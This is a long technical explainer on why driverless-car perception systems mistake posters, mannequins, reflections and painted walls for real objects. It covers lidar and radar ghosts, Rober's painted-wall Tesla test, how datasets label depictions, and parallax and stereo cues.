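Mannequins, cut-outs and inflatable figures can cause the reverse error, in which a system detects a depiction as a real person. A shop mannequin has the depth, height and outline of a person, so the checks that expose a poster would support the false detection. Movement is not a reliable test either, because a person waiting to cross the road may stand still and an inflatable figure outside a car showroom may wave its arms. A cardboard cut-out is easier to expose because it is flat, although a camera facing it directly may not capture that.

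Whether a detector marks a mannequin as a person also depends on how people labelled its training images. A car that brakes for a mannequin in its lane does roughly what the American tests with pedestrian dummies require, but those tests don't measure how often cars brake needlessly for mannequins beside the road.

The right response depends on the probability $p$ that the figure is a person, the harm $H$ of hitting a person and the harm $S$ of stopping needlessly. If the car will hit the figure unless it stops, and the figure would be harmless to hit if it isn't a person, stopping is better when

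$$pH>(1-p)S,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{S}{S+H}$$

If hitting a person is 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, the car should stop when the probability $p$ that a figure in its lane is a person is above about 0.1%. It should therefore stop even when the figure is almost certainly cardboard. A solid mannequin could damage the car or injure its passengers, which strengthens the case for stopping.

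For a figure on the pavement, $p$ has to be the probability that it is a person who will step into the road, which is much lower than the probability that it is a person. Slowing a little is usually enough, and it is less disruptive than stopping. Some police forces put life-size cardboard officers beside the road to make drivers slow down, and a driverless car that slowed for one would be responding as the police intended.

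## What do reflections and painted scenes do to a machine's sense of space?

A reflection can pass the same depth check as a solid mannequin, even though there is no object where the reflection appears to be. Suppose a car's sensor faces a glass wall 10 metres away, and a person stands 4 metres in front of the glass, slightly to one side and about 6 metres from the sensor. Light from the person can also travel 4 metres to the glass, bounce off it and travel another 10 metres to the sensor. It arrives from the direction of the glass after 14 metres, as if it had come from a second person standing 4 metres behind the wall.

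If the glass is a distance $g$ ahead and the person a distance $p$ ahead, the reflection appears at

$$d=g+(g-p)=2g-p$$

which here is 20 − 6 = 14 metres. This position stays the same wherever the viewer stands, so two cameras side by side will agree on it. Stereo cameras work out distance from how far an object shifts between their two images. For cameras 30 cm apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the shift is 300 divided by the distance in metres. Every part of a poster on the wall would shift by 30 pixels, which would show that the printed figure is flat and 10 metres away. The reflected person would shift by about 21 pixels, the correct value for a real body 14 metres away, and an outstretched hand would shift by a slightly different amount from the chest.

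The reflection also moves like a person, but in the opposite direction along the line of sight. If the person walks away from the car at 1.5 metres per second, $p$ grows and $d$ shrinks at the same rate, so the car's software may track someone walking towards it.

Software that has located the glass can flag anything that appears behind it as a possible reflection. It can safely discard everything that appears behind a mirror on a solid wall. Glass is harder, because a real person may be standing inside the building at the same 14 metres as the reflection, perhaps about to walk out.

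### Laser pulses at a glass wall

A lidar pulse can split when it hits glass. Some of the light may scatter straight back and give the correct distance to the pane. Some passes through and returns from real objects behind the glass. The rest bounces off as it would from a mirror and can, for example, hit a person and return by the same path. If that path is 14 metres each way, the light returns after about 93 nanoseconds. The sensor can't detect that the pulse changed direction, so it records a point 14 metres away in the direction the pulse was sent. Enough of these points form a ghost object, a false object that a sensor reports because light, laser pulses or radio waves bounced off something on the way.

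Clean glass at an angle may send almost none of a lidar's light straight back, so the lidar can miss a glass wall. Reflections can also create ghost points that look like walls where there are none. *3DRef* (2024), which presents a dataset for detecting reflective surfaces, describes such false walls in the maps of mobile robots that navigate with simple lidars.

Ordinary lidars keep only the strongest peaks in the returning light. In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) used a "full-waveform" lidar, which records how the light's strength changes over time and so preserves more evidence of its route. They collected 24,412 labelled frames in ten places with large areas of glass, such as offices and building entrances. They also made a separate three-dimensional map of each place, and counted a return from behind the glass as a ghost if it was too far from any mapped surface. Experts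 reviewed the labels, but the method suits fixed scenes better than busy ones, because a real person who walked behind the glass after the mapping would also be missing from the map.

Their model classifies each return as an object, glass, a ghost or noise, so it locates the pane as well as the false objects. It removed about 92% of ghost points. In a separate test of 102 frames, a standard detector marked 67.9% of ghosts as pedestrians when the lidar kept its three strongest peaks. After the model removed the points it classed as ghosts, that figure fell to 1.34%. The drop is probably so large because a detector needs a cluster of points shaped like a body, and a few leftover points rarely form one. The model also improved estimates of a moving sensor's position. Over a route of about 23 metres, the average error was 0.25 metres, compared with 0.72 and 1.55 metres under two ordinary lidar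 settings.

The results are impressive, but the ghost rate doesn't measure how often the model deletes real people, which would be a more dangerous error. The data cover glass in clear weather but not wet roads or polished metal. Commercial lidars typically don't output the raw signal, so Ikeda and colleagues had to build their own system to extract it, and a carmaker probably couldn't add this remedy through a software update alone.

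### One person, four radar positions

A plastered wall can act as a mirror for radar. A surface reflects like a mirror if it is smooth compared with the wavelength, and a typical car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, thousands of times longer than those of visible light. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) contains recordings of reflections from house and garden walls, parked cars, a kerb and a guard rail.

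Radar waves spread out, so they can reach a person by one route and return by another. If the glass wall in the example were plastered, the radar could report the same person in four positions:

| Route of the signal | Reported distance | Reported direction |
|---|---|---|
| Straight there and straight back | 6 m | Towards the person |
| Out by way of the wall, straight back | 10 m | Towards the person |
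| Straight there, back by way of the wall | 10 m | Towards the reflection |
| By way of the wall both ways | 14 m | Towards the reflection |

The radar calculates distance by halving the route's total length, so a signal that travels 14 metres out and 6 metres back appears to come from an object 10 metres away. The direction depends only on the last stretch of the route. The two ghosts at 10 metres are close to the wall, so a rule that discards whatever lies behind a known wall could miss them. Kraus and colleagues found this weakness in an earlier method of labelling ghosts.

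For their dataset, a pedestrian or cyclist moved away from a parked car, past reflective surfaces, and then came back. The researchers labelled 111 of these recordings by hand, totalling 71 minutes. The labelled recordings contained about 100,000 radar points from ghosts and about 600,000 from real objects. When the researchers trained two detectors without ghost labels, ghosts caused 36% to 59% of the false positives, depending on the detector and whether it had to tell pedestrians from cyclists. The share is probably lower in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose places that produce ghosts.

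Software can learn to recognise many radar ghosts, but it relies heavily on speed measurements. A network trained on the labelled data scored 0.94 out of 1 for real objects and between 0.52 and 0.72 for three kinds of ghost. Without those measurements, its score for real objects fell to about 0.6 and its scores for ghosts to about 0.15 or less. It then classed most ghosts as background, so speed seems to matter mainly because it separates moving things from the clutter around them.

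A radar ghost can be a useful warning, just as a cyclist's reflection in a shop window can. Radar waves that bounce along the road can reveal a car hidden behind the one in front, and the reported position is almost correct because the waves meet the road at a shallow angle. Signals that bounce off a wall can reveal someone round a corner if the software works out where that person really is.

### Reflections in camera images

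A single camera does not measure travel time, so its software must recognise a reflection by its appearance or surroundings, such as the frame of a mirror. In *Towards Reflected Object Detection*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors can learn to do this. They collected 21,059 images of ten kinds of everyday object, including cups, chairs and carrots, and labelled each object as real or reflected. They then added an output to five existing detectors to predict this label.

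The researchers measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. The best detector scored 0.77 for finding and naming objects, 0.79 for finding them and judging whether they were real, and 0.59 for doing all three. Judging whether an object is real may be harder than the 0.79 suggests, because the detector had only two answers to choose from, compared with ten names.

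The detectors made mistakes in dim scenes and when the reflected background looked like the real one. A shop window that reflects the buildings opposite might well cause the same problem, but the benchmark contains no people or vehicles. It also tests detectors that have been trained on labelled reflections, and most detectors never get that training.

Photographs with reflections differ from other photographs in many ways, which makes it hard to measure how much the reflections themselves harm an ordinary detector. For *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection*, Yalcin and Ekenel (2024) therefore collected 152 photographs of boats on reflective water and used software to make a copy of each with the reflections edited out. They ran eight detectors on both sets, with no additional training.

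Seven of the eight detectors did better without reflections, gaining 1.2 to 9.6 percentage points in average precision. With reflections present, some boxes enclosed only a reflection, and others enclosed a boat together with its reflection. An oversized box can matter as much as a false one, because an unmanned boat using it would treat the obstacle as extending further across the water than it does. One of the detectors still did better without reflections after extra training on images of lakes, rivers and seas.

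The exception was Co-DETR, the most accurate of the eight detectors, whose score fell by 1.8 points when the reflections were removed. It produced about 12% fewer false positives, but its boxes fitted the boats less well. Yalcin and Ekenel suspect this was because the editing sometimes stretched a boat downwards. If they are right, the results from the edited images also understate how much reflections harm the other detectors' performance.

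They then designed a filter that uses the fact that a reflection in water lies below its object. The filter slides each box upwards and discards it if the detector's confidence is higher in the area above. This cut Co-DETR's false positives from 14,120 to 9,228 and its correct detections from 483 to 475. Painting out the reflections had removed only 1,687 false positives, so many of the boxes the filter discarded probably had nothing to do with reflections. Nearly all the false positives had low confidence scores. Simply discarding every box with a score below 0.3 left 344 of them, but reduced correct detections to 428. The filter is therefore most useful to a boat that must not miss anything. It sometimes fails in crowded marinas, where another real boat may lie directly above the box, and its rule doesn't apply to a vertical mirror, which can put a reflection beside the object.

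Another approach is to find the reflective surface instead of judging each object. Wu and colleagues note that, since a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues, researchers have developed many methods for marking the part of an image that a mirror covers. *3DRef* extends the task to three dimensions. Its more than 51,800 indoor samples combine camera and lidar data, with labels for glass, mirrors and other reflective objects. A robot that finds the surface can treat objects that appear behind it as possible reflections and avoid driving into the glass.

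### The painted-wall test

On 15 March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, published a test of whether a car would drive into a painting of open road. His team built a polystyrene wall across a road and painted it to match the road and sky behind it. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* reports that a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through the wall at 40 mph. A lidar-equipped prototype based on a Lexus RX stopped before the wall.

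This was one of six tests. Tarita (2025) reports in *A Cartoonish Crash Test Raises Real Questions About Tesla’s Autopilot* that the Tesla avoided a stationary dummy and one that suddenly moved into its path, but hit a child-sized dummy in fog and in heavy rain. So the car could stop for obstacles its software recognised in clear conditions. Rober attributed the difference at the wall to lidar, which measures where a surface is regardless of the picture on it.

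That explanation is sound for a matt painted wall, but the prototype had different software as well as a different sensor, and the results don't show how much each contributed. A mirrored wall would have been a harder test for lidar, because many of the pulses would have bounced off the mirror and returned from objects elsewhere.

Critics also questioned Rober's independence because Luminar, which made the lidar, supplied the Lexus and promoted the video. Rober said Luminar hadn't paid him, according to Transport Topics' *Luminar Stock Jumps as Viral Video Backs Its Tech Over Tesla*. Luminar's shares rose 27% on the first day of trading after the video, so the company gained at least briefly. Luminar's stake in the result is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the test, but it doesn't explain why the Tesla failed to brake.

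### Was Autopilot on?

The most heated dispute was over whether Autopilot was on when the car hit the wall. An update to *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) lists among the objections that Autopilot appeared to be off in parts of the video and that the video used several takes. Rober then released the unedited footage. According to Futurism, he wrote that Autopilot had disengaged "17 frames before hitting the wall" and that his feet weren't touching the pedals.

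If the camera recorded 30 frames per second, 17 frames is just under 0.6 seconds. At 40 mph the car would have covered about 10 metres in that time, but a car needs roughly 20 metres to brake to a stop from that speed on a dry road. The last chance to stop had therefore passed while Autopilot was still engaged. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* adds that automatic emergency braking didn't prevent the collision either.

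Electrek suspects that the software detected the wall too late and handed back control instead of braking. The footage fits that account but can't confirm it. In earlier crashes where Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles, NHTSA found that Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average. Some critics think this helps Tesla avoid liability, though Tarita notes that Tesla has denied wrongdoing. The official figures still count a crash if Autopilot was on within the five seconds before it.

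A better objection was that Rober had tested Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system. Later in March 2025, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test on a closed course with FSD on. Dnistran (2025) reports in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* that the results differed between the two vehicles tested.

The first was a Model Y with Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3, and FSD version 12.5.4.2. It did not detect the wall on any attempt, and Paul had to brake each time because a truck was holding the wall up. According to Futurism, he then crept forward, and the car's display showed the wall only when the car was almost touching it. A slightly newer version of the software was available for that computer, but Dnistran doubts it would have made much difference.

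The other vehicle was a Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4, more detailed cameras and FSD 13. Its screen showed the obstacle early, and it stopped without Paul's help on every run. This disproves the claim that a car with only cameras can't detect a painted wall. But the cameras, computer, software and vehicle were all different, so it's unclear which change made the difference. The light was different too. MotorBiscuit reports that the Cybertruck's runs took place in the evening, and a wall painted to match a daytime sky is easier to notice at dusk.

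The two videos cover a few runs with software from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about Teslas sold now. Drivers are also very unlikely to meet a wall painted to match the road behind it. Tarita compares the test with a fatal crash in 2016, in which Autopilot mistook a bright white lorry trailer for open sky. The trailer was a lookalike, not a depiction, but it posed the same danger because the software treated a solid obstacle as empty space.

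### How a flat picture acquires depth

Tesla didn't respond when Popular Science asked for comment, and nobody outside the company knows what distances the Model Y's software had estimated. But the geometry of a camera image explains how such an error can happen. A pixel records the direction light came from, but not how far it travelled. A point on a real road and a point on a painted wall can therefore produce the same pixel if they lie in the same direction and have the same colour.

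A depth-estimation network is a trained model that assigns a distance to each pixel, often from a single image. It has to use regularities that it learned from other scenes, such as the way roads narrow towards the horizon or the usual size of a car. One regularity applies to any flat road. If the camera is at height $h$ and has a focal length of $f$ pixels, a point on the road that appears $y$ pixels below the horizon is at distance

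$$Z=\frac{fh}{y}$$

Suppose a car's camera is 1.4 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A patch of road 28 pixels below the horizon should then be 50 metres away. If that patch is part of a painting on a wall 20 metres ahead, a network that has learned to judge distance from how far a point is below the horizon will still put it at about 50 metres, which is 30 metres beyond the wall. At 40 mph, the car would reach the wall in just over a second.

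A single image may not reveal the error, because a perfect painting and the real road look identical from the right position. They stop matching as the car moves. After another 10 metres, the same painted patch would appear 56 pixels below the horizon, which suggests a distance of 25 metres, whereas a real patch would be 40 metres away. Software can detect this mismatch by comparing successive images, which a network that treats each image separately doesn't do.

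The same weakness makes depth networks less useful for checking whether a detected person is only a picture. A network that has learned the shape of human bodies may give the presenter on the Sydney bus a rounded chest and a nose that sticks out. The object detector would report a person and the depth network a solid body, but both outputs would come from the same printed pixels, so their agreement would add little evidence that anyone was there.

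## Why do object detectors treat pictures as the things they show?

Object detectors learn from images in which human annotators have drawn boxes around objects and named them. During training, the detector adjusts its internal settings until its own boxes and names match the annotators' as closely as possible. If the annotators drew a "person" box around a man on a poster, training rewarded the detector for reporting a person there.

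Annotators need a rule for posters because the label "person" could mean either that a person appears in the image or that one was physically present. Public datasets use different rules, and some of them train detectors to treat a pictured person as a real one, an error carmakers want to avoid.

### Five rules for the same poster

PASCAL VOC was a yearly contest in recognising 20 kinds of object in photographs. Its 2011 guidelines, which Hays reproduces in *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, told annotators to label objects in mirrors, and also objects in pictures, posters and signs if these were photorealistic rather than cartoons or symbols. Even a toy car counted if it looked just like a real one. Under these rules, annotators would have been right to label the presenter on the Sydney bus as a person. The rules were reasonable for a contest about recognising what photographs show, but would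 work poorly for a car.

For *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) labelled about 35,000 people in 5,000 street images. They asked annotators to search each image for "fake humans", such as statues, mannequins, reflections and people on posters, and to mark them as ignore regions, which count as neither objects nor background in training or scoring.

A year later, *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) put posters and reflections of people in a separate class. The dataset is much larger, with over 238,200 people in images from 31 European cities.

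Open Images, a general collection of about nine million photographs, gives a painted woman the same "woman" box as a real one but flags the box "IsDepiction". According to *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), 5.45% of the 14.6 million training boxes have this flag, or roughly 800,000. That percentage is for 600 kinds of object together, so the percentage for people alone may differ. If a developer trains a detector on every "woman" box and overlooks the flag, the detector will learn to label painted women as women.

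Annotators may also have left the hardest cases, photographic posters, unflagged, because neither the Open Images documentation nor the dataset's paper mentions photographs. The documentation gives a cartoon or drawing as examples, and the paper adds statues. Including statues creates a different problem for a driving system, because the same flag then covers both solid obstacles and flat drawings.

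Waymo instructs annotators not to label mannequins, statues, billboards, posters or reflections of people, according to guidelines reproduced in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025). Detectors normally treat everything unlabelled as background, so each poster becomes an example of something other than a pedestrian. The guidelines also exclude most people inside vehicles, so most of a bus's real passengers are treated as background, as is a man printed on its side.

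| Dataset | Label for a photographic poster of a person | Default effect in training | How scoring treats a "person" detection there |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2011 | Person | Raises the score | Correct |
| CityPersons | Ignore region | None | Not counted |
| EuroCity Persons | Separate class | Depends on how developers use the class | Error |
| Open Images | Person with a depiction flag, if the annotator flagged it | Raises the score unless developers use the flag | Depends on how developers use the flag |
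| Waymo guidelines | None | Lowers the score | Error |

Some benchmarks also group pictures with real people. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for software that tracks pedestrians through video, lists photographs, drawings and mannequins as "distractors", along with people who are sitting or lying down. This may suit a test of tracking upright pedestrians, but a car would need to respond very differently to a person lying in the road than to a drawing.

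Carmakers rarely publish the labelling rules for their private training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Li Auto's annotators had labelled pictured vans as vans before the crash in Hubei. Published rules show that labels can cause this error, but not that they did in that car.

### What one poster teaches a detector

Suppose a detector gives the man on a poster a score of 0.9 for "person". Training compares the score with the label and calculates a loss, a number that is larger the worse they agree. It then adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. With a common formula called cross-entropy, the loss for a score $s$ is

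$$L=\begin{cases}-\ln s & \text{if the label is "person"}\\ -\ln(1-s) & \text{if the label is "background"}\\ 0 & \text{in an ignore region}\end{cases}$$

For the poster, this gives:

| Label | Loss | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 | Pushes it up a little |
| Background | −ln 0.1 = 2.303 | Pushes it down strongly |
| Ignore region | 0 | None |

The strength of each push follows from the formula. If $z$ is the model's raw output before it becomes a score between 0 and 1, then

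$$\frac{dL}{dz}=s-y$$

where $y$ is 1 for "person" and 0 for "background". At a score of 0.9, a "person" label pushes the output up with a strength of 0.1, and a "background" label pushes it down with a strength of 0.9.

At a score of 0.9, one poster labelled as background therefore lowers the score as much as nine real people raise it. If the model can't distinguish the poster from the people, these effects cancel and the score stays at 0.9. In general, when the model can't distinguish the examples in a group, their score settles at the share that annotators labelled "person". In the earlier example of a street with one poster for every 99 people, the score would therefore settle at 0.99 even if every label were correct.

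Better labels therefore help only if the image contains something that separates posters from people, such as the edge of the advert. If posters are labelled as background, a detector that learns to use the edge can lower its score for posters without lowering its score for people, which reduces the total loss. Using the edge this way has no benefit if posters count as people or are marked as ignore regions.

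A separate class for depictions would create the same training pressure as a background label. If the model assigned the poster probabilities of 0.9 for "person", 0.05 for "depiction" and 0.05 for "background", the loss for the correct label, "depiction", would be −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, so training would strongly raise that label's probability. Unlike a background label, a "depiction" label would also show the rest of the car's software that there is a picture on the bus, and the software could check that judgement against other evidence.

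### Why researchers use ignore regions

Ignore regions were a sensible solution to a different problem, which is that annotators often can't tell whether a distant smudge in a street image is a person, or where one member of a crowd ends and the next begins. Treating those areas as background during training teaches the detector to miss real people. On Caltech, an older pedestrian benchmark, Zhang and colleagues reduced their detector's miss rate from 12.70% to 11.37% by excluding these areas from the background examples.

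Braun and colleagues found a similar benefit from skipping ignore regions during training. It lowered the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of permitted false alarms, from 10.9% to 9.4%.

These gains don't settle how to label a poster. Annotators are unsure whether a smudge is a person, but they usually know that a poster isn't one. Putting both in an ignore region discards that knowledge.

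Labeling posters as background still carries a risk. If a printed man looks almost exactly like a real one, training the detector to give him a lower score may also lower the scores of real people. Experiments with damaged labels suggest how much this could matter. Braun and colleagues deleted a random quarter of the boxes around people, so that training could use those people as background. The miss rate rose from 9.4% to 11.7%. Training on three-quarters of the data with intact labels gave 10.0%, so most of the harm probably came from the wrong labels rather than from having fewer examples.

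They also tested the opposite error by adding boxes that wrongly said "pedestrian". Adding 20% more boxes at random did little harm, leaving the miss rate at 9.4%. But the miss rate rose to 12.7% when the researchers added about 11,000 boxes, equal to 10% of the real pedestrians, in places that an early detector had mistaken for people. Wrong labels seem to do the most damage in places that resemble a person. Photographic posters do, so how they are labeled matters more than their small number suggests.

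Marking depictions also takes extra work. An earlier project had already outlined the people in the CityPersons images, so the annotators' tool could show them one real person at a time. But they had to search the whole image for posters and reflections. They may well have missed some, and a missed poster counts as background by default. The training signal for posters may therefore be inconsistent even within one dataset.

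### How a benchmark can hide the error

Ignore regions affect testing as well as training. CityPersons doesn't count a detection as a mistake if it matches an ignore region, so a detector that reports every poster as a person can get the same score as one that reports none.

Suppose a detector raises 100 false alarms in 1,000 images, and 20 of them are posters. CityPersons would count only the other 80. A researcher who eliminated the poster errors would see no improvement in the score, and the score would get worse if the change made the detector miss even a few real people. Researchers who choose between models by this score have no incentive to fix the problem.

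The EuroCity Persons dataset gives depictions of people their own label. Braun and colleagues counted detections of depictions and reflections as errors because of how a car would use the detector, though they noted that others could easily apply a more lenient rule. Clothes, depictions and reflections were major sources of error for their best detector, a version of the widely used Faster R-CNN model.

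Pictures also made up a growing share of the false alarms as the researchers made the detector more selective, which would be expected if posters get high scores. Raising the confidence threshold removes weak false alarms, such as an oddly shaped shadow, but keeps a clear photograph of a person, so it is a poor way to prevent false alarms from pictures.

The strictest setting in this analysis allowed about 0.004 false alarms per image, or one in 250 images. The camera recorded 20 images a second, so a detector that processed every image would raise a false alarm about every 12.5 seconds, too often for a car to brake each time. Braun and colleagues point out that commercial systems also use tracking, scene geometry and other sensors, and that driver assistance needs a false alarm rate of practically zero. If the trend continued at stricter settings, pictures would make up even more of the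 remaining errors. But the analysis covers a detector from 2018, and the share could be different for current models.

### When calling a painted horse a horse is correct

Some researchers want the behaviour that carmakers are trying to prevent. Cross-depiction recognition means recognising an object regardless of whether it appears in a photograph, a painting or a sketch. Several benchmarks reward it:

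- Photo-Art-50 contains photographs and artworks of 50 kinds of object.
- PACS has seven categories, including horses and people, in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers typically train a model on three of these styles and test it on the fourth.
- ImageNet-R tests recognition of 200 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of web images, in forms such as paintings, toys and embroidery.

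In all of them, "horse" is the right answer for a painted horse. A museum needs this to search its collection for horses.

Learning to recognise people in many styles of picture could also make a car's detector safer. A model that recognises people only by the fine texture of skin and cloth in sharp photographs may fail in fog or at dusk. One that has learned the general shape of a person from many styles is more likely to work in those conditions. It could also protect someone in a costume by recognising them despite the unfamiliar clothing.

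The cost comes from what the model learns to disregard. Let $f(x)$ be the internal description that a model computes from an image $x$. Perfect invariance to the medium would mean

$$f(x_{\text{real horse}})=f(x_{\text{painted horse}})$$

Any later step that received only $f(x)$ would then be unable to tell the two apart, however well it was trained. Some methods push models towards this invariance by penalising them when a second network can identify an image's style from $f(x)$. Real models are not perfectly invariant, so $f(x)$ usually retains some information about the medium, but a benchmark that checks only for "horse" does not reward this.

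Ordinary detectors get some of this training too. The CityPersons and EuroCity detectors both started from networks already trained to name the contents of ImageNet images. Braun and colleagues also tested training with random changes to image size and colour. These changes help a detector handle different distances and lighting, but they may also teach it to ignore an unusual colour cast or size that could have indicated a faded print or a giant face on a billboard.

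A model can recognise a painted horse and also detect that it is painted. It can have a second output for whether the object is physically there, like the one Wu, Wang and colleagues added to their detectors for reflections. PACS labels each image's style, so its images could train a model to name both the horse and the medium. They would be less useful for training a car to recognise a photograph on a bus, because the PACS photographs show real objects and the test doesn't cover pictures inside them.

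### Do detectors only match features?

Researchers who attack driving systems with phantoms think the attacks work because detectors match features such as outlines, edges and colours, which a good picture shares with the real object. They add that the training data contained no projected images labelled as phantoms, so the detectors never learned to tell them from real objects.

Object detectors match visual features, but this only partly explains why they treat pictures as the things they show. A detector that noticed the edge of a poster, or a projector's dim light on the road surface, would also be matching features. The labels determine which features reduce the loss. Under the PASCAL rule, features that expose a photographic poster are of no use, because the correct answer is the same for a pictured person and a real one.

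The second part is probably right about projections, which are rare on real streets. It fits posters less well, because they are common enough that several datasets have rules about them. Many detectors must have been trained on images containing posters, but with the posters labeled "person" or in regions ignored during training.

The EuroCity results are harder to explain this way. Braun and colleagues suggested adding depictions and reflections as classes in future training, so their detector apparently hadn't learned them as classes. Unless they excluded these areas, the detector would have treated posters as background during training, as Faster R-CNN does with anything outside a labelled person or an ignore region. Yet it confused posters with people.

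If so, training a detector on posters as negative examples isn't enough. There may have been too few posters, or the evidence that set them apart may have been too small or too far outside the bounding box for the model to use. Braun and colleagues favour designs that make more use of the whole scene. The researchers who studied phantoms reached a similar view and built a separate checker that uses light, context, surface and depth.

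A detector may therefore fail to learn the difference between pictures and real objects because its training labels don't distinguish them, but labels that do distinguish them don't guarantee that it will learn it.

### What happens when pictures count as negatives

A direct test of how much labels matter would be to train the same detector on the same images several times, changing only the label for depictions. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor et al., 2024) comes fairly close to this. It presents a dataset for very small models that run on cheap chips and detect whether an image contains a person, for example to control the lights in a room. A portrait on the wall could make such a model classify an empty room as occupied, so the dataset labels pictured people as "non-person" by default.

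The researchers compared models trained on Wake Vision with models of the same design trained on an older dataset, Visual Wake Words. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines false alarms with misses:

| Test images without a real person | Older dataset | Wake Vision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depictions of people | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Depictions of other things | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
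| No depictions | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The models improved almost as much on depictions of other things as on depictions of people. If the "non-person" label had been the main cause, the first two rows would probably differ much more. Wake Vision also has about ten times as many training images, even in its smaller, more carefully labelled version, and somewhat fewer label errors, so better data in general could account for much of the gain. Depictions of people remained by far the hardest of the three groups.

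The Wake Vision results give no clear sign that rejecting pictures made the models miss real people, but they don't rule it out. The models did better in most groups of people but worse on those far from the camera, scoring 0.59 against 0.67. Banbury and colleagues link this to the minimum size of a person in each dataset. Wake Vision leaves out people who fill less than 5% of the image, compared with 0.5% for the older set. These models also classify whole images and don't draw boxes, so a detector in a car might respond differently.

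Overall accuracy would barely reflect the problem. Only 978 of Wake Vision's 55,762 test images are in the group with depictions of people, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 1.8 percentage points of overall accuracy. Banbury and colleagues report results for this group separately, a simple improvement that other benchmarks could copy.

Training on other difficult negatives has worked well. In *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU*, Kozlov and Osokin (2018) wanted to stop a detector from mistaking poles and tree trunks for pedestrians. They ran the detector on road images without people, added the images that produced fairly confident false detections to the training data, and continued training.

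At first this reduced false alarms but also made the detector less accurate overall. The researchers suspected that it was learning to reject poles at the expense of finding pedestrians, so they made smaller adjustments at each step. The detector then missed 14% of objects instead of 24% at a rate of one false alarm per ten images. Its average precision stayed the same, and the strong false alarms remained, but with lower scores.

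This is encouraging, but tree trunks only resemble people, so better recognition can distinguish them from people more easily than it can posters. For posters, the benefit would probably be smaller and the risk of suppressing detections of real people greater.

Cyclists and other riders, whom a detector can mistake for pedestrians, provide another partial comparison. Braun and colleagues found that training a detector on riders as a separate class reduced the miss rate for pedestrians from 11.0% to 10.3% when they counted this mistake as an error, but only from 9.4% to 9.3% when they didn't. The extra class therefore reduced confusion without making the detector miss more pedestrians. They proposed also training on depictions and reflections as separate classes, which their dataset already labels.

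Such an experiment should report how often the detector misses real people who look like pictures, as well as its overall miss rate. Someone standing in a doorway or behind a shop window has a rectangular frame around them, like a person on a poster. A detector that learned to treat a frame as proof of a poster could miss that person just before they stepped into the road. An ordinary test set might include too few such people for these misses to affect the overall rate.

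## Which cues tell a picture from a thing, and do extra sensors settle it?

Besides the frame around a poster, sensors can measure several differences between real people and pictures, but each shrinks or disappears in some ordinary situations.

### Parallax and stereo

As a camera moves, nearby points shift further across its image than distant ones, an effect called parallax. When a car with a camera approaches a bus, a man printed on the bus stays fixed to it in the image, while a real man standing in front of the bus slides across it.

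Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h towards a bus parked side-on 20 metres ahead. Its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a man printed on the bus is 3 metres to one side of the car's path, so he appears 150 pixels from the centre of the image. Half a second later the car is 5 metres closer and he appears at 200 pixels. A real man who started at the same point in the image, but stood 2 metres in front of the bus, would have moved to about 208 pixels, a difference that software can easily measure.

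Parallax is weakest straight ahead, where a pedestrian matters most, because points there hardly move sideways. In that half second, the real man's image would still grow slightly more than the printed one's (38% against 33%). A stationary car gets no parallax. Video on a digital billboard can also make this check fail, because the filmed people move against a filmed background.

Stereo cameras have two viewpoints at once, so they work even when the car is standing still. The shift between their images, called the disparity, is

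$$d=\frac{fB}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $Z$ is the distance to the object. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, the side of a bus 20 metres away has a disparity of 15.0 pixels. If a real person stood with their back against it, the 0.3 metres of depth in their body would change the disparity by only about 0.23 pixels. For a person standing 2 metres in front of the bus, the change would be about 1.67 pixels.

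| Distance to the bus | Disparity of the bus | Change from 0.3 m of body depth | Change for a person 2 m in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 30.0 pixels | 0.93 | 7.50 |
| 20 m | 15.0 pixels | 0.23 | 1.67 |
| 40 m | 7.5 pixels | 0.06 | 0.39 |

A person's position is therefore much easier to measure than their solidity. At 20 metres, software that matches the two images to within a quarter of a pixel can tell that a figure is standing clear of the bus, but not whether it is a body or a flat print. Both signals shrink roughly with the square of the distance. The position check fails for someone leaning against the bus or about to board it, and it mistakes a free-standing cardboard cut-out for a person.

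Many cars don't measure depth this way. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* quotes an expert who thinks Tesla probably trains its software to judge depth from learned cues, because its front cameras are too close together for stereo. Leaf Jiang, whose company NODAR develops stereo systems, told the magazine that software using learned cues can confuse an adult at 50 metres with a child at 25 metres. Jiang has a commercial interest, but the geometry supports the point, since both would look the same height. Stereo cameras 0.3 metres apart would distinguish them, with a disparity of 6 pixels for the adult and 12 for the child. Billboards create the same ambiguity, as the 20-foot police officer on the billboard that stopped Weedman's Tesla would look as tall from 68 metres away as an ordinary adult would from 20 metres.

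### Lidar shape and radar returns

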